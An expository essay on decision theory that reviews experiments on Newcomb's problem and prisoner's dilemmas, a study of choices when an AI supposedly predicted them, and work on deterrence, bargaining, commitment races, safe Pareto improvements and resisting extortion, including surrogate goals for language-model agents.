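*Thinking through uncertainty*, a 1992 paper by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, includes an experiment in which 40 people faced Newcomb's problem. Shafir and Tversky replaced the mysterious being with a fictitious computer program that predicted choices from a database, so that nobody would think a choice could affect the past. Even so, 65% took one box. In a smaller 1979 experiment that did less to rule out such influence, 17 of 19 people took one box.

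*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes these results and adds two experiments with opposite outcomes. Participants imagined a game show whose host offered them $1,000. Before the show, a machine that had never been wrong had predicted whether they would take it. If the prediction was that they would refuse, $1 million had gone into their bank account. In one experiment 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, but in the other only 31 of 92 did.

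The experiment with fewer refusals used a different recruitment website, told people that the machine had collected its information before the show, and quizzed them on what they would receive if the machine was wrong. The other experiment's quiz covered only correct predictions. The researchers think the quiz mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained where the program got its information and most of their subjects still took one box. A quiz about correct predictions draws attention to the comparison between a million and a thousand, while one about all four outcomes shows that taking the $1,000 always adds $1,000. Both experiments excluded about 71% of the people recruited, mostly for failing such checks, so their results describe an unusually attentive minority.

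In *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, the economist Hammond (2008) presents the same payoffs as a bet. The agent already has the $1,000 and may bet it that the opaque box contains a million. She keeps whatever is in the box either way, but the predictor has put the million there only if it foresaw the bet. Hammond finds the bet quite tempting, although placing it is equivalent to one-boxing.

### Cooperating without knowing the other's move

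Shafir and Tversky also had people play prisoner's dilemmas, sometimes telling them what the other player had done. Pothos, Perry and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, give the rates of defection, which correspond to these rates of cooperation:

| What the player knew | Cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other had defected | 3% |
| The other had cooperated | 16% |
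| Nothing about the other's move | 37% |

This pattern conflicts with the *sure-thing principle*, which the statistician Leonard Savage stated in 1954. Under this principle, someone who would prefer an act if she knew an event had happened, and also if she knew it hadn't, should prefer it when she doesn't know. If the games were otherwise alike, then at least 18% of the time (37 minus 16 minus 3) players cooperated without knowing the other player's choice but would have defected if they had known it, whatever it was.

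A wish to return kindness can't explain this, because it should have made cooperation most common when people knew the other player had cooperated. Shafir and Tversky explained it as *quasi-magical thinking*. In the definition Hammond quotes, people act as if their action influenced the outcome, "even though they do not really hold that belief."

Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, turn this idea into a model. A player acts as if there were a probability μ that the other player will match whatever she does, and a probability 1 − μ that the other will choose independently. Let d be the probability that an independent player defects. With the usual points, cooperating is at least as good when

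μ ≥ (2 − d)/(4 − d)

If independent players defect half the time, μ must be at least 3/7, or about 43%. If they always defect, one third is enough, because a cooperator then loses only 1 point when the other player doesn't match her. In this model, μ is also the evidential gap, which measures how much a player can infer about her partner's choice from her own. The same choices could therefore come from someone who imagines that she influences her partner or from someone who knows that she doesn't but follows evidential decision theory. Daley and Sadowski treat imagining this influence as an error but acknowledge that evidential decision theorists defend the choices it produces.

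The two ways of thinking lead to different choices when the other side has already acted but the player doesn't know how. Daley and Sadowski suggest that people feel able to influence a choice that nobody has made yet, but not one that is already made. This fits an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people bet more on a coin about to be tossed than on one already tossed but still hidden. But it doesn't explain why most of Shafir and Tversky's subjects took one box, since the program had already made its prediction. Evidential reasoning explains both of Shafir and Tversky's results, because an agent's choice remains evidence about the other side's move until she learns what it was, even if the move has already been made.

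People may also cooperate when they don't know the other player's choice because they don't think the problem through. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, a companion paper by Tversky and Shafir, suggests that people may have a good reason for an act in each possible case but lose sight of those reasons when they don't know which case is real. A 2021 attempt to repeat two of the paper's experiments succeeded with only one, according to FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalog of replications.

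Pothos and colleagues found support for this simpler explanation. They gave some students prisoner's dilemmas and others a card game with the same payoffs, in which a card drawn from a pack replaced the other player's move. Not knowing the other move or card had a much weaker effect than in 1992, and the effect was about as strong with cards as with people. A bias toward cooperation can't explain the result with cards. A player might still feel that her card attracts a matching one, as Langer's bettors seemed to feel about an untossed coin, but nobody in the card game had predicted her choice or reasoned like her. *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* (Croson, 1999) reports the same effect in a game that wasn't a dilemma.

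### Acting to get a good sign

In the prisoner's dilemma, an evidential reasoner can at least say that the other player thinks as she does. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, studied a case closer to Nozick's example of a son who chooses his career to avoid a sign of disease. They had 38 students hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They told some that people who could bear the cold longer after exercise tended to live longer, and told others the reverse. On the second attempt, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told went with a longer life.

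Few people would defend this on reflection. The philosopher Dilip Ninan takes the usual reaction to medical cases as evidence that people don't really have evidential intuitions. The students' behavior suggests that people sometimes pursue good signs even in medical cases, though perhaps only when they can avoid noticing that they are doing so. *Effort denial in self-deception* reports a similar experiment in which women changed how much pain they tolerated when their tolerance supposedly indicated how good their skin would be in future, but their reports of how hard they had tried shifted in the opposite direction. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010) reports four experiments in which people tracked dots on a screen after hearing that speed was a sign of high or low intelligence. They adjusted their speed to get a flattering result only when the feedback on their speed was vague.

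The students in effect produced the good sign themselves and then believed it. A consistent evidential decision theorist wouldn't do this, because if she noticed that she was keeping her arm in the water to get a good sign, she would know that her endurance was weak evidence about her health.

Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment was about voting. They gave each of 315 students one of two theories about which voters decide the margin of victory in an election. More students said they would vote when their theory allowed them to imagine that voting would bring out others who thought like them, although a single vote had the same effect under both theories. The evidential reasoning is easier to defend in this case, because a person's decision to vote could be real evidence about like-minded people. Neal still rejects it and thinks that someone with no other motive for voting should stay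 at home.

### Predictions attributed to AI

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado report a larger test with real money, consisting of four studies with 1,305 participants. In the basic task, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI system had predicted their choice, that Box B held $3 only if it had predicted one-boxing, and that nothing they did could change the contents. The researchers didn't say how accurate the system was, and it didn't actually make any predictions.

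In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided the contents. In the second study, with 601 participants, 45% took one box when AI was mentioned and 15.3% did with a random generator. Some participants first chatted with a language model instructed to make them feel understood and then tell them it knew what they would do. The chat made no detectable difference, and 42% of them took one box. Across both studies, mentioning AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

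Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated AI as an authority on their own behavior. That figure includes people who would have left the dollar anyway. When a random device had filled the box, 15% to 26% left the dollar even though no theory recommended it. AI raised the share who left it by about 15 percentage points in the first study and 28 in the second.

The third study asked 303 people about three imaginary situations:

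- A job applicant has finished her interviews with one company and can now accept an interview with another. The first company has already decided whether to make an offer, and it does so only for applicants it expected not to interview elsewhere.
- A freelancer can apply for a well-paid task alone or for a poorly paid one as well. The platform has already given priority for the well-paid task to people it expected to apply for nothing else.
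- A phone customer can claim free data. The company has already given a cheaper plan to the customers it expected to use little.

People turned down the extra benefit in 10.6% of cases when nobody had predicted them, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when a human expert had, so the effect also occurs with human predictors. But participants had nothing at stake, and some of their explanations suggest that they misunderstood the situation. One freelancer expected that "the AI will screen me out if I try to apply to both". The platform had already decided, so this was ordinary causal reasoning from a false belief.

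In the last study, 201 people chose five times, learning the result after each round. The supposed AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the rest. About half of each group took one box at first. That share stayed stable in the group predicted to one-box and fell to 30.6% in the group predicted to two-box. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's choices changed, while its predictions stayed the same.

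Naito and Shirado compare this result to a self-fulfilling prophecy, but simple learning would also produce it. Box B was always empty for people the program expected to take both boxes, so they got nothing if they took only Box B and $1 if they took both. People in the other group who took only Box B got $3 every time and saw that the prediction was correct, so they had little reason to switch.

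The researchers also stress that the 30.6% was still twice the rate with a random generator, even after the AI had failed repeatedly. However, only participants who kept taking one box saw it fail repeatedly, while those who always took both saw it predict correctly every time. The comparison group chose only once, so its results don't show how many people would still leave the dollar after several rounds with a random generator.

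### Why they left the dollar

Naito and Shirado suggest that AI shifted people from causal toward evidential reasoning. With these prizes, evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above

1/2 + 1/(2 × 3) = 2/3

With Newcomb's prizes, the threshold is only 50.05%. Participants in the second study estimated, on average, that the AI would match their choice 62.1% of the time without the chat and 62.9% with it. At 62%, one-boxing is worth $1.86 by the evidential formula and two-boxing $2.14, so an evidential reasoner with the average belief would have taken both boxes.

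The researchers found no significant difference between one-boxers' and two-boxers' ratings of the AI's accuracy. If the one-boxing came from people who thought the AI was much more accurate than the average rating suggests, one-boxers should have rated it higher than two-boxers did. However, participants estimated the accuracy only for the choice they had made, and the evidential calculation needs the accuracy for both choices.

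Naito and Shirado infer from the similar ratings that one-boxing requires more than confidence in the predictor. They call the other requirement internal coherence, meaning that a person expects her act to match what she anticipates doing, and so to show what the AI would have predicted. Coherence can explain why two people with the same high estimate choose differently. It doesn't lower the two-thirds threshold, which already assumes perfect coherence.

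Naito and Shirado also fitted statistical models to the choices. On their measure of fit, where lower is better, a model of purely causal reasoning scored 729, purely evidential reasoning 716, and a mixture of the two 713. A model that simply assumed one rate of one-boxing with AI and another with a random generator would score roughly 670, so the mixture fails to explain much of the difference between the two conditions. Naito and Shirado estimate an 82.6% probability that AI increased evidential reasoning, which they acknowledge isn't decisive.

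Participants' accounts suggest several kinds of reasoning. One wrote that if the AI was accurate, they could get the most money only by taking Box B alone, which is the evidential argument. Others expected the AI to predict that they would play safe by taking both boxes, so they took only Box B. If they were right about the AI, Box B was empty and they got nothing, so neither evidential nor causal decision theory supports their choice. One-boxers also tended to be more willing to take risks. Some may have seen a choice between a certain dollar and a chance of three dollars, forgetting that people who took both boxes had the same chance.

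Some participants may have doubted that the contents were really fixed, since they had only the researchers' word for it. Ninan argues that anyone facing Newcomb's boxes should have at least a small suspicion that they aren't. With the usual prizes, a one-in-a-thousand chance of this is enough for a causal decision theorist to take one box. In Naito and Shirado's task the chance would have to be one in three, which requires a much stronger suspicion. Such a suspicion would explain why people left the dollar more often with AI than with a random wheel, because only the AI could use information about what they chose.

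### What the choices say about rationality

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* rejects the argument that common intuitions support evidential decision theory because most people one-box. The majority choice changes with how the problem is presented, so two-boxers also can't claim public support. Philosophers' opinions don't settle the matter either, since in a 2020 survey about 40% favored two-boxing and 31% one-boxing.

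People who take both boxes don't necessarily reason like causal decision theorists either. The philosopher James Joyce says that a two-boxer should still hope to learn that she had refused the $1,000, since this would mean that she was almost certainly rich. Participants in the game-show experiments were asked to imagine waking up with no memory of their decision. In the experiment where most people took the $1,000, 56 of the 61 who took it said they would prefer to learn that they had. Perhaps they doubted that the machine was so accurate, or thought they were being asked whether they stood by their choice.

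Naito and Shirado report that one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, though they don't call it irrational. They get this range because 42.9% of the participants who heard about AI left a dollar behind. That was one of the four dollars available if the program always predicted one-boxing, and the only dollar available if it always predicted two-boxing. With a real predictor that was right 70% of the time, one-boxers would have averaged $2.10 and two-boxers $1.90. Two-boxers would still say that each one-boxer had given up a dollar, so the experiment couldn't have settled which choice was rational even if the predictions had been real.

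Naito and Shirado's task also had no other player, so participants had nobody to repay and no reputation to protect. This helps isolate the effect of a prediction, but the driver in the desert does have someone to repay. He also faces an open problem, whereas the participants faced a closed one. The closest result to his situation comes from Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemmas, where players who knew that the other player had cooperated did the same only 16% of the time. But these players hadn't promised anything, and nobody had cooperated with them because of a prediction about what they would do.

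## Bargaining and threats

The stranded driver and the stranger both want the lift to happen. In other dealings, people have to settle how to share a gain, or one side can harm the other. John Broome's story of a shepherd and a wolf, which Greene treats as another version of the driver's problem, involves both. A shepherd leading his flock down a mountain meets a wolf in the last narrow pass. If the wolf lunges, it will probably catch only a scrawny sheep, but half the flock will die of fright or fall over a cliff. Both would do better if the wolf let the flock through and the shepherd then gave the wolf his juiciest lamb. But once the flock is safe, the shepherd has no reason to hand over the lamb, so a wolf that can predict this will lunge.

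Greene uses the same figures as in the desert example, with the lamb worth $1,000 and half the flock worth $1,000,000. A shepherd who would give up the lamb loses $100,900 on average when he meets a wolf, and one who wouldn't loses $900,000.

But the stranger didn't strand the driver, whereas the wolf is the danger that the shepherd gives up a lamb to avoid. If wolves learn which shepherds give up lambs, they may wait for those shepherds. With Greene's figures, a shepherd who gives up lambs loses more overall than one who refuses if he meets wolves more than about nine times as often.

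### Retaliating after deterrence has failed

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives an example of a threat between farmers. Two farmers share a lane to the public road and maintain it together. One proposes to stop helping, since the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone if he has to. The other replies that he will then let the lane go to ruin, which is the worst outcome for both.

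If this threat works, the farmer who made it never has to carry it out, whereas the driver has to pay exactly when his promise has worked. Carrying out a failed threat is more like leaving the $1,000 behind after seeing that the second box is empty.

It can still be useful to be someone who would do it. Suppose an aggressor attacks only those he expects not to hit back, and he predicts correctly with probability p. Let D be the harm of an attack and c the further cost of retaliating. A person who would retaliate expects to lose (1 − p)(D + c), and one who wouldn't expects to lose pD. Being disposed to retaliate is better when

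p > (D + c)/(2D + c)

If retaliating would harm the victim as much as the attack, a disposition to retaliate benefits the victim only if the aggressor predicts it correctly more than two thirds of the time. If retaliating would do nine times as much harm, the aggressor must be right more than about 91% of the time. With a good enough predictor, it can therefore be useful to be disposed to retaliate even when retaliating would be far worse for the victim than the attack.

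Nuclear deterrence is the threat philosophers have discussed most. Kavka's *Some paradoxes of deterrence* (1987) describes a nation that can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely work, but if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. David Lewis points out in *Devil's bargains and the real world* that an idle threat may not be enough, so the nation may have to make itself disposed to retaliate.

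Gauthier defended retaliation in 1984. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs his argument for a superpower that wants only to minimize harm to everyone:

1. Intending to retaliate has the best expected result, because it will probably prevent an attack. The intention is therefore rational.
2. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
3. Retaliating must therefore be rational too, even though it would only add to the harm.

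The argument also works in reverse. If retaliating is irrational, step 2 implies that the intention to retaliate is irrational too, however useful it would be. Gauthier therefore needs a reason to start from the intention instead of the act, and his was that a rational agent chooses dispositions first and then acts on them. The philosopher Mark Vorobej objected that the best disposition after an attack is not to retaliate, so an enemy who can foresee the change in disposition has no reason to fear retaliation. MacIntosh raised the same objection about cooperation.

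Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, answers the same objection when it concerns cooperation. He says it is perverse to claim that the best policy for a situation becomes wrong merely because the situation arises. This is a fair answer about promises, but it works poorly for retaliation. Retaliating is part of the best policy for avoiding an attack, but nobody in this debate thinks it is the best policy for a country that has already been attacked.

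The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculations made sense only if some earlier commitment guaranteed the retaliation. If a machine launched the missiles automatically, a causal decision theorist could also deter an attack, and nobody would have to decide anything afterwards. MacIntosh applies the solution he gave for cooperation, which is that the superpower's leaders should come to prefer retaliating before any attack happens. Parfit doubts that people could come to believe that pointless and suicidal retaliation was rational just because the belief would be useful. Changing one's preferences for the same reason looks no easier.

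### Gauthier's second theory

By 1994 Gauthier had concluded that his defense of deterrence was mistaken. He now held that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if the agent still expects to do better than if she had made no commitment. The driver passes this test, since being home without $1,000 is better than being in the desert. The shepherd passes too. The farmer whose threat has failed does not, because carrying it out would leave him worse off than if he had made no threat and maintained the lane alone. He also cannot make the threat sincerely if he knows that he will have no reason to carry it out.

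This test separates promises from threats, but it also rules out some good promises. In Gauthier's example, a farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If his neighbor helps and he returns the help, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, and he learns which before his turn comes. Promising to help whatever happens is worth 6.4 to him on average. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with 0, less than the 5 he would have got by harvesting alone, so the test lets him break it.

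His neighbor can foresee this. She gets 10 if she helps and he returns it, 0 if she helps and he doesn't, and 9 if she stays at home. A promise he will keep only if he is lucky is worth 8 to her, so she stays at home. Under Greene's theory, he should follow the plan that would have been best before anyone knew whether he would be lucky, so they can make the deal.

Gauthier's remedy was to apply the test to whole policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices, even when retaliating loses money in a particular case. Suppose nine threats have each saved the firm $10,000, but a tenth has failed and will cost $30,000 to carry out. Even after retaliating, the firm will be $60,000 better off than if it had never had the policy, so it should retaliate.

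If carrying out the tenth threat would cost $200,000, the policy no longer passes the test. Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the person who made it, and he says that a rational agent cannot sincerely make such a threat. This rules out threats of suicidal nuclear retaliation, even where the formula above favors being disposed to retaliate.

Gauthier's new test doesn't solve the problem in the amended story of Parfit's coconut. The man's policy of ignoring threats once saved his life, so he is still better off than if he had never had it, and by that test he should still refuse to give in.

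### Dividing ten dollars

In an *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a whole number of dollars out of $10. If she accepts, he keeps the rest, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who does whatever is best at the moment will accept $1, since the alternative is nothing. A proposer who knows this will offer her $1 and keep $9.

If the proposer knows that she refuses any offer below $5, he offers $5 and keeps the other $5, since a lower offer would leave him with nothing. Turning down $4 would be irrational under both causal and evidential decision theory, but she never has to do it, and being someone who would do it earns her $4 more. By the same reasoning, she would do even better if she were known to refuse anything below $9.

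The proposer can also have a disposition. If he never offers more than $3, a responder who knows this and can still adjust will settle for $3. But if the responder refuses anything below $5 and the proposer never offers more than $3, both get nothing, even if each has predicted the other perfectly. They can both foresee this outcome, but their predictions don't determine which of them should give way.

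Newcomb's problem leaves no room for bargaining, because the predictor follows a fixed policy and only the agent's disposition is open. If the predictor could change its terms, the agent might do better to be known as someone who leaves the $1,000 only if the other box would hold $2,000,000. The desert story also leaves out bargaining by fixing the reward at $1,000. If the trip costs the stranger $300 and the lift is worth $1,000,000 to the driver, any price in between would leave both better off. A driver known to pay any price may have to pay nearly all of the million. A driver known to refuse to pay more than $1,000 may get a cheaper lift, but may get no lift at all if the stranger is known to refuse less than $2,000.

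People seem to avoid this problem more often than this reasoning suggests. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had people divide €12, with €2 for the proposer and nothing for the responder if they failed to agree. In one version, the responder first announced a minimum that she could not lower. If both cared only about money, she should have demanded €10. Responders demanded about half, and were less greedy than proposers in the ordinary game, although the two positions had the same incentives.

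In another version, both sides could commit at the same time. A proposer had nothing to gain from committing, because he could wait to see the responder's demand and then match it. Proposers committed anyway, again to about half. By the late rounds, nearly all the pairs in both versions with commitment reached a deal, while those playing the ordinary game still lost money through refusals. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain the pattern best. The two sides agreed on who should give way because both considered an equal split fair, but people may disagree where no division is so obviously fair.

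### Racing to commit

Schelling saw bargaining as a struggle in which each side tries to convince the other that it has committed itself. Pei (2025) models this struggle in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. Two players divide a pie, and each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a share. If only one commits, she gets the share she demands. If both stay flexible, they follow a customary division. If both commit and their demands add up to more than the whole pie, they lose it.

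When the players meet only once, a player who commits always demands the whole pie. Suppose custom gives each player half when both are flexible, and one of them considers demanding 60%. If the other is flexible, she would get 80% on average, rather than 60%, by demanding the whole pie with probability 0.6 and staying flexible otherwise. If the other has committed to more than half, demanding 60% always destroys the pie, while the mixed strategy saves it whenever she stays flexible.

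Being able to commit can leave both players much worse off. Let c be the cost of committing as a share of the pie, and suppose each player values every slice equally. If both behave alike, each must be indifferent between committing and staying flexible, which happens when the other commits with probability 1 − 2c. With a cost of 5%, each demands everything 90% of the time, so they destroy the pie in 81% of their meetings. Each player's expected payoff is 5% of the pie, compared with half if neither could commit. With a cost of 1%, they destroy the pie 96% of the time. In the other equilibria, one player demands everything and the other gives in.

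Pei shows that precedent can restore moderate demands. If each division becomes the custom for the next meeting, there are equilibria in which patient players with low costs commit to demanding half nearly every time. Like the other remedies that rely on repetition, this requires a long series of meetings.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts will want to commit as early as possible. Such an agent gives in to any commitment it learns about before making its own, and it gains by making one that others learn about before making theirs. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out her steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it, but if both do it at once, they crash.

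An agent commits "first" here if it makes its commitment without taking the other's into account, even if it does so later in time. An agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has learned much or thought for long, when it is most likely to choose badly. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullies severely but disagree slightly about which demands count as bullying. When they meet years later, each treats the other as a bully.

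Theories on which people should follow the best plan from some earlier standpoint have this problem too. Greene's theory evaluates plans as if from the beginning of everything, so if both players follow it, neither plan comes first. Each player's best plan depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on the first player's plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the inventors of functional decision theory, replied to Kokotajlo that a responder can randomize between accepting and refusing an unfair demand. If she thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6, she can accept with a probability just below 5/6. He then expects slightly less than $5, so he gains nothing by asking for more. If the proposer never offers more than $3, she accepts a $3 offer with a probability just below 5/7. He averages almost $5 and she averages about $2.14, whereas two inflexible players would get nothing.

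The rule removes the reward for greed and keeps some of the gains when two people honestly disagree about fairness. The responder still gives up 86 cents on average compared with accepting the $3 offer, which benefits her only if proposers foresee her response and make better offers as a result. She also needs some idea of what is fair before she can apply the rule. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem since 2009, didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about this one game into a general decision theory.

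Another remedy is to make commitments conditional. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) distinguishes an unconditional promise to avoid certain acts from a promise to cooperate if the other side makes the same promise. A conditional promise of this kind works like the programs that read each other, so each side must reveal its strategy. It also works best when both sides already agree on what counts as cooperation. A compulsory delay before commitments take effect would let people withdraw if they saw that their commitments would clash, though they might then compete to be the one who doesn't withdraw.

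### A game with the same incentives and better outcomes

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2022 that players could agree to improve every possible outcome without first agreeing on who should win. They called such an agreement a *safe Pareto improvement*. It is a Pareto improvement because it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and it is "safe" because this holds however the players would have played.

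Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate it with a version of Chicken. The second player also has a third option, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and herself 0. She would never choose it, because swerving is always better for her. The players agree to replace the contest with a *token game*, in which each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They bind themselves beforehand to acts and payments that produce these results:

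| What they choose | Ordinary game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares and the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", for example, the second concedes in the real game and the first pays her 3 of his 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

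Each payoff in the token game is half the ordinary one plus 2.5, so players should make the same choices in both games. In either game, a player should dare if she thinks the chance that the other will dare is below one in six. Whatever the two choose, neither is worse off in the token game than in the ordinary one.

A simpler agreement would be to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each player 3 on average. But a player who expects to win the contest expects a payoff of 5 and will refuse. If both expect to win, no single division of the gains will satisfy them. Both can still accept the token game, because it gives 5 to whoever wins, and they lose much less if both turn out to be wrong.

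The token game has to keep some of the danger. If the players agreed that two "dares" would give them 4 each, daring would always be at least as good as swerving, and nobody would have a reason to back down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a way to profit even from the remaining danger, in a version of Chicken without the option to concede. If both players dare, they avoid the real crash but pay an outsider the 24 points they saved, so they still suffer the agreed loss. They sell the outsider the right to this payment beforehand. If each is expected to dare one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point, which they share.

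DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, build similar improvements into programs that can read each other's code. When the original programs would clash, the new ones replace the result with one that is better for both players.

These proposals require two people in conflict to be able to make a binding agreement about how to fight, and to believe that the new game won't change how either of them plays. There are often several possible improvements, so the players may start bargaining over which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on 50,000 randomly generated games of each of seven sizes. Allowing payments produced more and larger improvements, but it also tended to make it harder to agree on one, since money can move from one player to the other. The players have less to lose in this second dispute,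 though, because they can play the original game if they can't agree.

### Extortion and the refusal to pay

A person who always does what is best at the moment is an easy target for extortion. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to do $10,000 of damage unless his victim pays him $1,000. If she believes him, paying is cheaper, and he threatens her because he can predict that she will pay. If he knew she would refuse, he would have nothing to gain from the threat and would leave her alone. People who refuse to pay may therefore receive fewer threats, just as trustworthy people receive offers that others don't.

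Gauthier suggested in 1994 that it might be rational to have a policy of resisting threats, in which case nobody in a fully rational world would have reason to make them. Functional decision theory supports a similar policy, as it does in Parfit's island case.

The blackmailer has to be a very good predictor, however. Let H be the harm he threatens, R the ransom, and p the probability that he is right about a given person. Suppose he threatens everyone he expects to pay and nobody else, and always carries out his threats. Someone who would pay loses pR on average. Someone who would refuse loses (1 − p)H, because he sometimes threatens her by mistake. Refusing is the better disposition when

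p > H/(H + R)

With these figures, he must be right more than 91% of the time, or more than 99.9% if the harm is a thousand times the ransom. In the desert, a small reward and a large benefit made it worthwhile to be trustworthy even if strangers could barely predict the driver. Here, a small ransom and a large harm make refusing worthwhile only if predictions are very accurate. Ordinary human judgment, at about 60% accuracy, is far too poor to protect people who refuse.

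Refusing is easier to justify if the blackmailer might not carry out his threat. If he carries it out only one time in ten, refusing is the better choice as long as he predicts the victim's response correctly just over half the time. Carrying out the threat usually leaves him worse off, so a blackmailer who did whatever was best at the moment would never do it. But he may have made himself someone who always follows through, as the bomber on Parfit's island did. He might do this by having a visible temper, which would make his threats credible as Frank thought a conscience makes promises credible. If his victim never gives in, the two are in the same position as the proposer who won't offer more than $3 and the responder who won't accept less than $5.

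A policy of refusing threats also requires a way to tell them from other demands. The wolf would gain a scrawny sheep by lunging even if no shepherd ever gave it a lamb, so a shepherd who refuses on principle loses half his flock without deterring the wolf. Refusing could deter a wolf that came to the pass only to collect lambs, but the shepherd may not be able to tell which kind he has met. In the quarrel over the lane, the farmer who threatens to let it go to ruin may say that his neighbor is the one exploiting him. If each regards the other's demand as extortion and refuses it, nobody maintains the lane.

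Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, try to make threats less harmful instead. The owner of an AI agent gives it an extra goal that she doesn't share, such as preventing other people from burning their own money. A blackmailer can then threaten to burn his money instead of spending it to hurt her. The agent must respond to this threat exactly as it would to a threat against the owner, because if it cared less about the burning, the blackmailer would do better to threaten her. The researchers tried four ways of producing this behavior in language models, and found that fine-tuning a model or building extra steps around it worked better than just instructing it. If the blackmailer carries out his threat to burn the money, the owner is unharmed, but she still loses the ransom whenever her agent gives in.
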